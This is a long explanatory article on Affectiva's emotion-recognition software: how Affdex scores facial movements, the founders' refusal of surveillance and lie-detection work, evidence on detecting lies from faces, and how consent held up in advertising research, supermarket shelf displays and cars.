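# Affectiva's promises on emotion AI: opt-in consent and the refusal of surveillance and lie detection

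## The company, its software and where its promises came from

Affectiva is an American company whose best-known software product, Affdex, infers people's emotions from video of their facial expressions. Rana el Kaliouby, a computer scientist, and Rosalind Picard, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the company in 2009 as a spin-off from the MIT Media Lab. Affectiva calls its field Emotion AI, meaning software that infers emotional states from faces, voices or bodily signals. Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of eye-tracking systems for cars, bought the company in 2021. In the years before the sale, the founders said publicly that they would not sell the software for security, surveillance or lie detection, and that people should consent before it measured them.

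### From autism research to advertising and cars

Picard set out the case for "affective computing", the older name for the field, in a 1995 paper. According to Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Feel?*, a journal rejected it, and one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She turned the paper into a book. El Kaliouby came across the book in 1998 as a student in Cairo, according to PBS's *Can AI Learn to Understand Emotions?* She went on to a doctorate at the University of Cambridge, where she wrote MindReader, a program that recognised emotional states from faces. It learned from videos of actors performing hundreds of expressions, which came from an existing library for teaching autistic children how to read other people.

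Her first application was for autistic people too. She proposed an "emotional hearing aid", a pair of glasses with a tiny camera that would read the face of whoever the wearer was talking to and prompt the wearer how to respond. Even in this sympathetic use, the technology measured someone other than the person who chose to use it. The US National Science Foundation first turned the project down as too difficult and later funded it. Smithsonian magazine's *Smile, Frown, Grimace and Grin* reports that El Kaliouby moved to the Media Lab in 2006, and that her team spent three years refining the device and testing it at a school in Rhode Island.

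El Kaliouby and Picard showed their work to the Media Lab's corporate sponsors. Firms in retail, banking and robotics wanted it, and el Kaliouby logged twenty suggested uses. In 2008 the two asked Frank Moss, then the lab's director, for a bigger research team. He refused and told them to start a company. PBS reports that they did so reluctantly.

Advertising soon became Affectiva's main business. WPP, a holding company for advertising agencies, invested in 2011. David Berman, then Affectiva's chief executive, said in AdExchanger's *Affectiva Bids For The Emotion Attribute* that market researchers relied mostly on surveys, while Affectiva could collect valuable data "passively". By 2014 its clients included Kellogg and Unilever. MIT News reported that Affectiva recorded about 1,500 people in the United States and Europe for Mars as they watched more than 200 advertisements, then linked their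 expressions to sales of the products.

Picard left in 2013 and has since worked mainly on health, partly through Empatica, which makes wearable devices for medical research. *Metadata, and How You Feel* (Kift, 2015), a summary of a New Yorker profile of Affectiva, links her departure to the company's drift from medical to corporate work. This account of her motives is second-hand, but it fits what she did next.

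In 2014 Affectiva released a software development kit (SDK), code that a customer licenses and builds into its own product. Carmakers became the next large market. They wanted to know whether a driver was drowsy, distracted, drunk or angry, and by March 2017 Affectiva (2017) was reporting a notable rise in their interest. Smart Eye was competing for the same contracts. On 25 May 2021 Smart Eye (2021) announced that it would buy Affectiva for $73.5 million in cash and stock. Smart Eye already had 84 production contracts with 12 of the world's 20 largest carmakers. With Affectiva it acquired an advertising business that, by its own figure, served 70 percent of the largest advertisers.

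### From video to an emotion label

Affdex is based on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed in the 1970s. The system breaks every visible facial movement into numbered "action units", each corresponding to the contraction of one or more muscles. For example, action unit 4 is a lowered brow, and action unit 12 is a pull at the corners of the lips, the core of a smile. Affdex automates the coding of video, which a trained person can do by hand, but very slowly.

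*AFFDEX SDK* (McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2016), a paper by the company's engineers, describes how the first SDK worked. The program first finds a face in the frame and draws a box around it. It then locates 34 landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and discards the box if it cannot place them with enough confidence. Next it measures skin texture in the area these landmarks define by recording the directions in which brightness changes between small patches. Furrows and wrinkles leave distinctive patterns in those measurements. A separate classifier for each facial action turns the pattern into a score from 0 (absent) to 100 (present). Finally, the program combines the action scores into scores for seven emotional expressions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt.

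The current version keeps this order but replaces the hand-designed texture measurements with neural networks. *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches for new faces every half second and follows four points on each face (the outer eye corners, the nose tip and the chin) in every frame. It straightens the face, shrinks it to 96 by 96 pixels and passes it to two networks, which together score 20 movements. To reduce noise, it smooths the scores over time and subtracts a baseline taken from earlier frames, since glasses, hats and hands can otherwise look like expressions.

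The scoring depends on labelled examples. Affectiva collected about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching advertisements, and trained coders marked which movements occurred in them. During training, engineers adjust the networks until their scores agree with the coders' labels, and the finished program then applies the result to new faces. Popular accounts, including the one Kift quotes, describe the software as comparing each new face with countless earlier ones, which is roughly right, except that the comparison happens mostly during training.

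Bishay and colleagues tested the newer version on 8,200 videos kept out of training. Their measure can be read as the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen example of a movement above a randomly chosen example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average over all movements was 0.88, up from 0.84 for the older version. The score was 0.97 for smiles but only 0.71 for dropped jaws. Scores also varied by group and were lowest for people aged 65 and over, at 0.71.

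The last step, from movements to an emotion, is a weighted sum. For anger it has this form, where each AU is the score of an action unit and each w is a positive weight:

anger = w₄·AU4 + w₁₅·AU15 + w₂₄·AU24 − w₁·AU1 − w₂·AU2 − w₁₂·AU12

A lowered brow (4), lip corners pulled down (15) and pressed lips (24) raise the score. Raised brows (1 and 2) and a smile (12) lower it, because they seldom occur with the first group and their presence suggests a false alarm. The program then normalises the total.

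The engineers derived the weights from EMFACS, a companion to the coding system, rather than from the 55,000 videos. In EMFACS, which McDuff and colleagues cite as an unpublished manuscript of 1983, Friesen and Ekman listed the movements that go with each emotion. So the program learns from the labelled videos how to recognise a lowered brow, but the claim that a lowered brow with pressed lips means anger comes from the psychologists' list.

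### Movement, feeling and identity

Affectiva's *The Emotion Behind Facial Expressions* says that the coding system represents what occurs on the face without assigning it any emotion. In 2019, El Kaliouby said in *Software that detects how you feel*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist?, that the science of mapping a movement to a feeling was "less well understood". The emotion score is therefore best read as the likelihood that a face shows a certain conventional expression. It does not measure how strongly a person feels something, or whether they feel it at all.

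The podcast's host, Caterina Fake, ran Affectiva's phone app on a well-known BBC interview from 2017, in which an expert's small children burst into the room behind him. He seemed to her to be grimacing as he pushed his daughter back, but the app reported 100 percent joy, and she took this as a charming discovery about his real feelings. The app had measured the shape of his mouth, though, and a man who is mortified on live television may also stretch his lips outwards and upwards.

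The general reliability of the inference is disputed. iMotions, a company that sells Affdex to researchers, points to studies in which the software's joy and anger scores agreed with electromyography, which records electrical activity in the facial muscles through electrodes. This is decent evidence that Affdex detects movement but hardly evidence about feeling, since the electrodes measure muscles too. A paper from the Partnership on AI, a consortium that Affectiva joined, cites a review by Barrett and colleagues that found "insurmountable difficulties" in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. Some error may be tolerable for an advertiser averaging over hundreds of viewers, but it is much more serious for one person under suspicion.

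The two Affdex papers describe face detection, which finds a face in an image and measures it, rather than face recognition, which matches the face to a known person. The 2016 version also estimated a person's gender and whether they wore glasses, but it did not identify them by name. The lack of a name gives people limited protection, because an employer who runs the software on a work laptop already knows whose laptop it is, and a customer with a separate recognition program could run both on the same video.

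### Why one program suits so many buyers

Affdex gives customers a series of numbers for each face, frame by frame. An advertiser can average the joy scores of a few hundred viewers to find the moment when a joke worked. A carmaker can watch for closed eyes and a turned head. An employer could track one worker's scores through a day of video calls, and a police force could track a suspect's in an interview room. All of these buyers could use the same program. They differ in whom they film, whether that person knows, and what happens to the person afterwards.

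People were considering less welcome uses of the technology early on. Kift quotes Picard recalling that prospective customers asked, "Can you spy on our employees without them knowing?" In 2015 Smithsonian magazine suggested that, with more research, the software could probably be used to watch airport crowds, spot likely shoplifters or detect lies, and noted that el Kaliouby had resisted such applications. Ekman, who had co-written the coding system underlying this work, also published a warning. *Who Should Know How You Are Feeling?* (Paul Ekman Group, 2014) named Google, the National Security Agency and Walmart as bodies that might soon track emotions without people's knowledge or consent. Employers' interest has lasted. Patent records cited in The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among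 the companies interested in data on how people feel at work.

Surveillance here means watching people who have not agreed to it, whether the watcher is a state, an employer or a shop. Lie detection means inferring from facial or bodily signs that a particular person is being deceptive. Affdex has no output for deception, so a customer who wanted a lie detector would have to add that inference, for instance by treating a brief look of fear as a sign of guilt.

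The way Affectiva distributed the software made such uses harder to prevent. Anyone with the SDK could build the scores into their own product. Affectiva's *3 New Emotion Tech Features That Will Boost Your Digital Experiences* advertised that a later version could follow several faces at once and measure "the mood of a crowd", and that all processing stayed on the customer's device. Local processing is good for privacy because no video travels to Affectiva's servers, but it also means that Affectiva does not see whom its customers are filming. The software also works on recorded video, so the person filmed need not be present during the analysis. Because the program itself did so little to restrict buyers, limits had to come from the company's choice of customers and from use restrictions, which are licence clauses that forbid a customer certain uses.

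### The MIT group's policies

Picard's Affective Computing group at the MIT Media Lab had an academic model for such limits. The lab publishes two policies from the group, one for experiments and one for building systems. The page is undated and lists a work from 2020, so their current wording may be newer than Affectiva. But the concern predates the company. Picard's 1997 book has a chapter on potential concerns, and in 2004 she co-wrote a paper on privacy and "ethical contracts" for emotion sensors.

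The policy on experiments requires an MIT ethics committee to approve every experiment on people before it begins. Participants take part willingly, knowing what is involved, and can withdraw their consent at any time. They can ask the group to delete their data, and they can choose to have the researchers alert them to what an experiment may reveal about them. They also have "absolute authority" over the release of any information that would breach their anonymity. The group ties the policy to the federal rules on informed consent and to the Belmont Report of 1979, the standard American statement of research ethics. But the policy covers only participants in the group's own studies.

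The group's policy on system development is looser. The group pledges to use "any reasonable means at our disposal" to protect the privacy and "empowerment" of users, and its examples include encryption, avoiding the storage of sensitive data, keeping identities separate from emotional data, and sharing protocols that require informed consent. The policy doesn't rule out any buyer or purpose, and it doesn't mention surveillance or lie detection. It protects "users", a term that would ordinarily include a driver whose car monitors her but not a shopper in front of a hidden camera or a person facing someone in emotion-reading glasses. Neither policy includes terms binding a company that takes the technology out of the laboratory.

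### What Affectiva promised

Affectiva promised not to sell its software for security, surveillance or lie detection, and to measure only people who had opted in. Opting in meant being told about the measurement beforehand and actively agreeing to it, so silence did not count as consent. El Kaliouby traces the refusal of security and surveillance work to a conversation at Picard's kitchen table when the company left MIT, and in 2011 the founders turned down an investment that conflicted with it. She, Picard and their colleagues made these promises in scattered statements, including magazine interviews, a podcast and a company blog post. PBS reported similar terms in the company's licensing agreement.

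## Turning down security, surveillance and lie-detection work

The hardest test of their promises that the founders have described came in 2011, when they refused an investment. El Kaliouby told Should This Exist? that Affectiva was a couple of months from shutting down when the venture arm of an intelligence agency offered to invest about $40 million. The agency wanted the software mainly for security, surveillance and lie detection. She gave the podcaster Tim Ferriss much the same account (2020), adding that the founders had to think hard because they did not know whether they had an alternative. They later raised a smaller sum from investors who shared their aims. In Science Focus' *Rana el Kaliouby on teaching computers to read our emotions*, a 2020 interview, she said the company had raised a little over $53 million in venture funding in total. The agency's offer was about three-quarters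 of that.

### What the founders turned down

Raffi Khatchadourian's January 2015 profile of Affectiva in the New Yorker touched on government interest. Kift summarised the profile a month later for a privacy research group at New York University, and writes that el Kaliouby and her colleagues said they had turned away government inquiries. Kift also quotes Picard on companies' requests. Besides the question about spying on employees, Picard remembered people who asked how their customers were feeling and one prospective client who wanted to put the software into terminals and measure people there. She refused because "we have respect for the participant", and said that it is tough for a little startup to send a paying customer away.

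The Associated Press' *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?* (2018) reports that a CIA-backed venture capital fund took an interest in Affectiva, and that el Kaliouby and her colleagues declined after some soul-searching. "We're not interested in applications where you're spying on people," she said. Inquirer Technology, which carried the report at length (2018), also includes her broadest statement of the rule, that the company had shunned "any security, airport, even lie detection stuff".

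The CIA-backed fund and the intelligence agency's venture arm seem to be the same investor, but el Kaliouby did not name the agency in either later interview, and the 2018 report gives no date or sum for the approach. The government inquiries in the New Yorker profile may be separate. She told Ferriss that Affectiva had turned down "millions and millions of dollars" of funding and business, basically from the government, which suggests more than one approach.

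These accounts all rely on the founders' word, and none includes confirmation from an agency or a fund. A story about refusing intelligence funding is also good publicity for a company that asks people to switch on their webcams. Still, the accounts agree where they can be compared, and Picard had less reason to promote Affectiva because she had left by the time the profile appeared.

Two uses described in the press also came uncomfortably close to lie detection. The New Yorker profile, in Kift's summary, described a possible use in video calls, to work out what the person at the other end "is not telling you". Smithsonian magazine suggested later in 2015 that an airline might run hundreds of video applications through Affectiva's cloud service to find flight attendants with a convincing smile. Neither article ties its example to a particular customer. Neither use is lie detection in the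 strict sense, since nobody accuses the caller or the applicant of deceiving anyone, but both involve reading a face to check whether a person means what they show or say.

### The reasons for refusing

El Kaliouby gave her reasons in passing, over several interviews, and the simplest concerns covert use. Affectiva required people to opt in, but security cameras are most useful for watching people who would refuse, such as shoplifters. The refusal of surveillance therefore follows almost directly from the promise about consent. The connection to lie detection is looser, because a person can take a lie detector test voluntarily. An airport could also put up a sign asking passengers for permission, but a passenger who says no may miss the flight, so agreement under that pressure would mean little.

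She also worried about authoritarian states. On the podcast Should This Exist?, she gave the example of a citizen who smirks at a political message. The software registers the smirk as a sign of doubt, and an autocratic leader uses it against them. A government that punishes smirks will frighten people even if the software misreads what the smirks mean. On the same podcast, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the danger of a system so accurate that it catches a flash of anger the person never noticed and got over at once. El Kaliouby replied that Affectiva could detect a nod or a smile but was not in the business of reading thoughts.

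The example is less persuasive as a reason to refuse an American fund, which answers indirectly to an elected government. To cover that case, the argument needs the further premise that software spreads beyond its first buyer or that governments change. El Kaliouby did not state this in the interview. She did say that technology is neutral and that everything depends on how people decide to use it, and a company that believes this has to care a great deal about who its buyers are.

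Her remaining reason, trust, is partly commercial. Affectiva's programs learned from people who let the company film them, and by 2015 it had more than three million videos from some 75 countries. El Kaliouby said that if people ended up wearing "a poker face all the time", the designers of the technology would have failed. People who suspect that an intelligence agency is using the camera have good reason to keep a straight face or leave it off, and either would spoil the data that advertisers pay for. Employees can object as well. Google had just said it would leave a Pentagon contract after its staff protested. But the need for trust restrains a company only if the people on camera can find out who its other customers are, and only while their participation is worth more to it than the agencies' money.

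### Whether refusing changes anything

The Pentagon contract was Project Maven, which used computers to search drone footage for suspicious patterns and signs of a coming attack. Robert Work, the former Pentagon official who launched it in 2017, said in a story carried by Inquirer Technology that losing Google hurt because the company was "very, very good at it", but that other companies would continue the work. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, likewise told el Kaliouby on Should This Exist? that once people know something can be done, somebody will see a business in it. She conceded that he was right. Kift thought security agencies were probably already developing their own emotion-sensing software.

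Later events partly support them. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, 24 discreetly placed cameras tracked visitors at a conference on government purchasing in Liverpool in February 2020 and catalogued small contractions of their facial muscles. The US Army Research Office has also funded research on lying. In *Automated Dyadic Data Recorder (ADDR) Framework and Analysis of Facial Cues*, Sen, Hasan and colleagues at the University of Rochester used one of its grants to study the faces of liars. They used OpenFace, a free program that scores action units much as Affdex does, so an agency can get such scores without Affectiva.

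Yet Work's remark also counts in favour of refusing. If losing a skilled supplier hurts a project, then a refusal at least slows the work or lowers its quality. People may also refuse to take part in something they think is wrong even if they don't believe they can prevent it, which is closer to how Picard talked.

Unlike Affectiva, Neurala, another Boston startup, accepted security work. It was building software for Motorola that would help police body cameras find a person in a crowd by their clothes and appearance. Its chief executive, Max Versace, said that Neurala chose only principled partners and was not part of any "totalitarian, Orwellian scheme". Brian Brackeen, chief executive of the face-recognition company Kairos, refused to sell to law enforcement or for government surveillance because doing so "opens the door for gross misconduct by the morally corrupt".

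Versace's approach allows some good work that a ban would rule out, such as finding a lost child. But Neurala would have to vouch for Motorola, for every police force that buys the cameras, and for whoever runs those forces in ten years. Brackeen needs to know only who the buyer is. El Kaliouby's rule is mostly about uses, which lets Affectiva sell drowsiness detection to carmakers even though that is also a form of monitoring. But a supplier can check a customer's name much more easily than it can check what the customer does with the software, especially when the customer runs it on its own devices.

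Kift objected that a government can get the data without buying anything. If people let a company record their expressions, the authorities could demand the recordings with a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. Under the American third-party doctrine, people have weaker constitutional protection for information they voluntarily gave to a company. Kift asked whether the law might class expressions as metadata, which it protects least. She also imagined agencies using millions of recorded reactions for predictive policing, and suspecting anyone who reacted to some piece of information in the same way as a suspect group.

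Affectiva's privacy policy, dated 14 July 2022, a year after the sale to Smart Eye was announced, leaves room for some of this work. The company says it must disclose personal information to public authorities that make lawful requests for national security or law enforcement. It also says it may provide information when "assisting law enforcement with respect to suspected or known illegal activities", which goes beyond a legal duty because it would let Affectiva help the police without a court order. The policy offers some protection, since the company keeps data about expressions separate from anything that could identify the person. But a recording still shows a face, and the policy notes that customers may forward identifying details about the people they recruit.

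This is a gap in the protection of people who opted in, but it doesn't make the refusal pointless. An investigator with a subpoena might get old recordings of someone watching advertisements, whereas the founders refused to supply a working system that an agency could use on anybody.

### Whether a face can give away a lie

El Kaliouby said Affectiva was able to do lie detection but chose not to. She told Ferriss that a liar's face involuntarily shows microexpressions, brief, subtle movements such as a twitch of the eye or lip, which a high-speed camera can catch. "Our technology can totally do that today," she said. In the same year she told Science Focus that nobody had yet "cracked" the step from an expression to the emotion behind it. Both statements can be true if she meant only that the software can detect the twitch. Treating the twitch as a sign of guilt is a further step, and an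 innocent person under questioning may also be frightened.

In the 2019 review that the Partnership on AI cited, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people express the same emotion in very different ways, depending on their culture and situation, and that the same expression can go with several emotions. People scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but they also often scowl when they aren't angry. A facial expression therefore gives some information, but too little to judge a particular person's emotion with confidence.

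Ekman and Friesen, whose coding system underlies Affdex, proposed in 1969 that lying shows in the face. *Deception Detection in Dyadic Exchanges Using Multimodal Machine Learning* (Samuels, Rugolon and colleagues, 2025) reports that DePaulo and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2003 and found little evidence for nonverbal signs of lying. It also reports that people who try to tell lies from truth are right about 54 percent of the time.

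Sen and colleagues tested one supposed sign of lying, the smile, on 151 pairs of people who talked by video. According to the "duping delight" theory, liars enjoy deceiving people and their pleasure shows. One person in each pair, the witness, looked at a picture for 30 seconds, and the computer then told them to describe it honestly or pretend it showed something else. The other person asked questions and decided whether to believe the answers. Witnesses earned a bonus when the questioner believed them, and questioners earned one for judging correctly.

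The liars smiled slightly more, but the difference was negligible, with a Cohen's d below 0.10. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If smiling follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.10 means that a randomly chosen liar smiles more than a randomly chosen honest person about 53 percent of the time, or 0.53 on the scale where Affdex scored 0.97 for recognising smiles. A program that recognises smiles very well can therefore still be almost useless for detecting liars by their smiles.

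The difference was clearer in the questioners, who smiled more when the witness lied (d = 0.40), although they judged correctly only 57 percent of the time whether the witness was lying. Sen and colleagues suspect that the liars were trying harder to be liked. Among the witnesses' other facial movements, only pulled-down lip corners differed noticeably between liars and honest people, and that difference is not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

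The study by Samuels and colleagues is much smaller, with 22 pairs of strangers in Stockholm. In 12 pairs the speaker completed seven sentences about their own life truthfully, and in the other 10 they made up the answers. The researchers trained programs on all but one pair, used them to classify the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair.

| What the judgement was based on | Correct |
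|---|---|
| Facial movements and gaze only | 36–55% |
| Voice only | 64–68% |
| Human listeners in the conversation | 59% |
| Best combination of voice and face | 77% |
| Always answering "truth" | 55% |

The programs that used only the face did no better than someone who believes everybody. The program that scored 77 percent in the detailed results (the abstract has 71) never accused an honest speaker, but it missed half of the liars. Its score is thin evidence that the face adds anything, because it was the best of 24 combinations of data and method that the researchers tried on only 22 pairs, and it beat the best voice-only programs by just two pairs.

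Both studies used OpenFace rather than Affdex, and the liars in both had little to lose. Lies with more at stake may show more clearly. Even so, the strongest reason for refusing to sell lie detection was probably that it would not have worked well enough to use on anyone. The reason el Kaliouby gave Ferriss was that it did not fit the company's purpose.

Airports, which she ruled out by name, would be an especially bad place to try lie detection. Sen and colleagues note that American airport officers trained in microexpressions missed at least 16 travellers whom the authorities later linked to terrorism. Even a far better detector would flag mostly innocent people if few passengers were lying. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 passengers are lying about something serious, and that the detector is right about nine people in ten, whether they are lying or not. It would flag nine liars and 999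 honest passengers, so about 99 of every 100 people stopped would be innocent.

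## What opt-in consent required, and a shop shelf that did not ask

Affectiva's promise about consent covers more than its refusal of security work, because it applies to every face the software measures. It is also easier to weaken, because a company can call a ticked box consent even if the person had no idea what the box meant or no real choice about ticking it. People have opted in if someone told them about the measurement beforehand, they understood what it involved, they actively agreed, and they could have refused without losing anything that mattered to them.

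Several weaker arrangements pass for consent. A sign at a shop door gives notice, but a customer who walks past it may not have read it and hasn't agreed to anything. An opt-out system measures everyone who doesn't object, so it treats silence as agreement. Anonymity concerns what happens to the data after it is collected, so a company can keep no names and still film people who would have refused.

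### Picard's "ethical contracts"

Five years before Picard co-founded Affectiva, she and Reynolds argued in *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004) that designers build moral decisions into an emotion sensor: which emotions it recognises, who sees the results, and what they do with them. Drawing on contractualism, the view that moral principles must be justifiable to each person, they argued that designers should disclose these decisions so that users can accept or reject the terms. They were already worried about covert use, and cited a call for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for emotion sensors that would help detect criminal intent and could work without people's knowledge or consent.

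Sixty-four people properly completed an online questionnaire testing the idea. Everyone read four imaginary scenarios in which a computer sensed an emotion and used it to recommend music or news. For 31 of them, each scenario came with a contract stating who would see the data, what it was for and how the sensor worked. On a scale from 1 (privacy "completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"), the average rating was 2.6 without a contract and 3.4 with one. The contract made no significant difference to whether people would use the system.

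The contract helped, but the average stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The contract also promised anonymity and a single harmless use, and readers had to imagine a month in which the system had worked as promised. Those generous terms may have helped more than the contract itself. The published statistics are consistent only if the analysis treated 256 answers, four from each person, as if they came from 256 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

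### An advertisement, a webcam and a question

Affectiva's ordinary advertising research best fits its promise of opt-in consent. Gabi Zijderveld, then the company's chief marketing officer, described it in MIT Technology Review's *When our devices can read our emotions* (2019). A market-research firm recruits and pays a panel of people. At home, perhaps after answering a survey, a panel member sees a request to watch an advertisement while Affectiva records and analyses her face. If she agrees, the software uses her webcam and scores her expressions frame by frame.

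*How Transparency and Consent Can Build Trust in AI* (Pang, 2022), a post on Affectiva's blog, gives the company's most detailed wording on consent. The opt-in is an explicit question, separate from the terms and conditions, and "the camera cannot be activated if people do not agree". Panel members can take the survey with the camera on, take it with the camera off, or leave. Advertisers see only combined results, not the videos, and panel members can ask Affectiva to delete their own videos.

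This process does well at informing the panel member and asking her to actively agree, but it is less certain that she understands what she is agreeing to. She probably knows that an advertiser wants her reaction, but may not realise that her face could also help to train software for cars. Zijderveld said that the company's advertising tests had supplied much of the data behind its algorithms. Zijderveld also said that people quite quickly forget the camera is there, which gives advertisers more natural reactions but means that the panel member is no longer thinking about what she agreed to. Asking for consent again for every study keeps this problem small.

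The participant seems to lose little by refusing, since she can finish the survey with the camera off, though Pang does not mention whether she would earn the same fee. Her control afterwards is weaker than the blog post suggests. Affectiva's privacy policy offers people access to their own personal information "with consent of our customers", so a client may have a say in whether she sees it. Even so, the arrangement meets any reasonable standard of opt-in consent.

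### Cloverleaf's shelf

In January 2017 Cloverleaf, a San Diego company that made digital signs for stadiums and shopping centres, launched shelfPoint, which used Affectiva's software, at a retail trade fair in New York. It was a strip of screens along the edges of supermarket shelves, where price tags usually go, with a sensor at eye level. MarTech's *Cloverleaf's new grocery shelf displays watch shoppers, track their emotions* describes how it worked. A shopper ten feet away might see animated cola bubbles, and one closer up might see a particular product. Once someone stood within five feet and looked at the display, the sensor captured their image and located points on the face, such as the edges of the mouth and the eyebrows. Affectiva's software, running in Cloverleaf's cloud, inferred an emotion from those points. If several people stood there, the nearest person's emotion was used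 to represent the group.

The system also estimated shoppers' age, gender and ethnicity, which it classified as white, black, Hispanic, northern Asian or southern Asian. VentureBeat reported that it recorded how long people lingered, could tell if the same face came back within 24 hours, and could change the advertisements when a shopper looked displeased. MarTech described changing the advertisements as a future feature, and so did Affectiva five months later, so the first version probably did not do it.

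On 23 June 2017 Affectiva promoted the product on its blog in *Partner Spotlight* (2017), a post based on a conversation with Cloverleaf's chief executive, Gordon Davidson. The post explains that physical shops want to know as much about their customers as Amazon does. "The process must be passive," it continues, and shoppers should not have to subscribe or change what they do. This passage describes the aims of a partner and its retail customers, so it would be unfair to quote it as Affectiva's policy on consent. But Affectiva published it to promote a product that used its software, and did not add that anyone should ask the shoppers first.

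ShelfPoint fails all four tests on this evidence. Neither the launch coverage nor Affectiva's post describes any sign telling shoppers about the sensor. A shop might have put one up, but without one, few people who saw cola bubbles on a shelf would guess that the shelf was estimating their ethnicity. Looking at a display is not agreement, and the process required nothing new of shoppers, so it had no step where they could actively consent. To refuse, a shopper would have had to know about the sensor and avoid a busy part of the shop.

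Davidson's defence was that shelfPoint kept no video or pictures and did not know who anyone was. "We'd never be able to identify you," he told VentureBeat. If that was true, it removed some serious dangers, because there were no pictures for a thief to steal or the police to demand, and no one could attach a bad mood to a customer's name. The 24-hour feature complicates this defence, because the system had to keep some description of each face for up to a day and compare new faces with it. It could therefore single out one shopper from all the others, even without knowing who that shopper was.

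The original complaint also applies to anonymous data, since the shelf still measured people who had no say in it. McStay (2020), in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, adds that such data can affect people as members of a group. He borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's image of a sardine that may think the net is meant for it, when the net is meant for the whole shoal. Davidson said the ethnic categories would help shops judge whether marketing to particular groups was working. A shop that learns how Hispanic customers react to a promotion can use that to decide how to treat the next Hispanic customer, without knowing anyone's name.

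The shops may not have needed to read faces to increase sales. Davidson told MarTech that sales rose by an average of 37 percent in a ten-week trial at a grocer, but he credited the moving display and had no data on whether reading emotions helped. In its post, Affectiva acknowledged "a fine line" between engaging shoppers and making them feel that Big Brother was watching. Cloverleaf's answer was to introduce the product gradually.

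This is hard to reconcile with the promise. Picard had once refused, out of respect for participants, to work with a client who wanted to measure people at terminals. Four years after she left, shelfPoint measured shoppers in much the same way. Zijderveld said in 2019 that Affectiva would not do surveillance where people could not opt in, and that it had become much stricter about licensing than it was "even a few years ago". She may have had deals like Cloverleaf's in mind, though she did not name any.

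### Passengers in cars

The same difficulty is less severe in cars, because someone in the car may well have agreed. According to Electronic Design's *Affectiva Brings Emotion to Driver Monitoring Systems*, the first release of Affectiva's product for carmakers, in 2018, tracked the faces and heads of everyone in the cabin at once. A buyer can read the manual and press "accept" on the dashboard, but the children, friends and colleagues she drives have done neither. A taxi passenger could agree through an app, but refusing might mean losing the ride, and a delivery driver who objects might lose the job.

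Even the buyer is becoming less free to refuse a cabin camera. According to Smart Eye, carmakers had to add cameras to get the highest rating from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, after it began to set standards for driver monitoring. Someone who wants the safest car may therefore have to accept the camera.

A driver who falls asleep can kill people who never agreed to that risk, so a carmaker has a strong case for detecting drowsiness even without the driver's consent. That case does not extend to detecting the mood of a passenger in the back. In conference slides from 2019, Affectiva listed "purchase recommendations" as a way to make money from the cabin, alongside the safety features. Ken Bell, a consultant interviewed for *In cars (are we really safest of all?)* (McStay and Urquhart, 2022), made a useful distinction between systems that benefit the person they sense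 and systems that manipulate that person for the owner's ends. A carmaker could apply this distinction by leaving drowsiness detection on and keeping everything else off until each occupant agrees.

Affectiva has little control over whether it does so. MediaPost's *In-Car, Facial Recognition Senses Emotions Of Driver, Back-Seat Passengers* reports that at a 2018 demonstration, Affectiva's representative said the company did not record what the system noticed, but that those using the system later could decide what to do with the data. Carmakers would also sell the system under their own brands, so a passenger might never learn that Affectiva was involved. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy expert, told McStay and Urquhart that personal information from connected cars would flow without drivers' consent. She compared data about emotions to health records, which she thinks no one should disclose without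 a person's positive agreement.

### A failed bill and a wary public

American lawmakers had considered a stricter rule for television. In June 2013, Representatives Michael Capuano and Walter Jones introduced a bill after reports that telecommunications companies were exploring video recorders that could monitor viewers. The *We Are Watching You Act of 2013* would have required any such service to display "We are watching you" on the screen while it collected pictures or sound. The company would also have had to offer an otherwise identical service without the collection, and to get express consent before passing the information on, unless a court ordered it to do so.

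The bill was excellent on informing people and on letting them refuse without losing anything. It was weaker on making sure they understood, since it let companies put the explanation in the terms and conditions, which hardly anyone reads. It also did little for guests. On a WNYC Studios programme, the journalist Hiawatha Bray pointed out that a neighbour who drops in "didn't sign on for this", and a passenger in a car is in the same position. The neighbour would at least have had the on-screen warning. ProPublica's *H.R.2356* records that the bill went to a subcommittee the day after its introduction and got no further. Similar bills in two other Congresses did not become law either.

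A November 2015 survey suggests that many people shared the lawmakers' unease. McStay asked 2,068 people in the United Kingdom about five uses of emotion detection, including outdoor advertisements that scan onlookers' faces and change if the reaction is poor. On average, 50.6 percent were not OK with it in any form, 30.7 percent were OK with it if the data was anonymous, and 8.3 percent did not mind being identifiable, so anonymity would have satisfied about two people in five. Among people aged 18 to 24, 31 percent objected, compared with 66 percent of those over 65. McStay did not ask whether permission would change their minds, so the results bear more on Cloverleaf's defence than on Affectiva's promise.

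The Partnership on AI cites two polls from 2019. In a Pew Research Center poll in the United States, 15 percent of people said it was acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, and 54 percent said it was not. The question mentioned recognition, so some of those 54 percent may have been objecting to identification rather than to emotion reading. In an Ada Lovelace Institute poll in the United Kingdom, only 4 percent approved of using face analysis to monitor job candidates' mood and personality. Attitudes may have changed since then.

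People in the industry were more relaxed, but many supported opt-in consent. McStay interviewed companies, lawyers and privacy campaigners between 2015 and 2017 and found a "weak consensus" for it, partly because companies feared looking creepy. He expected the consensus to be short-lived. The exceptions came from advertising, Affectiva's main market, and retail, Cloverleaf's market, where few interviewees objected to reading people's emotions in public places if the data was not legally personal.

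### When a yes is not enough

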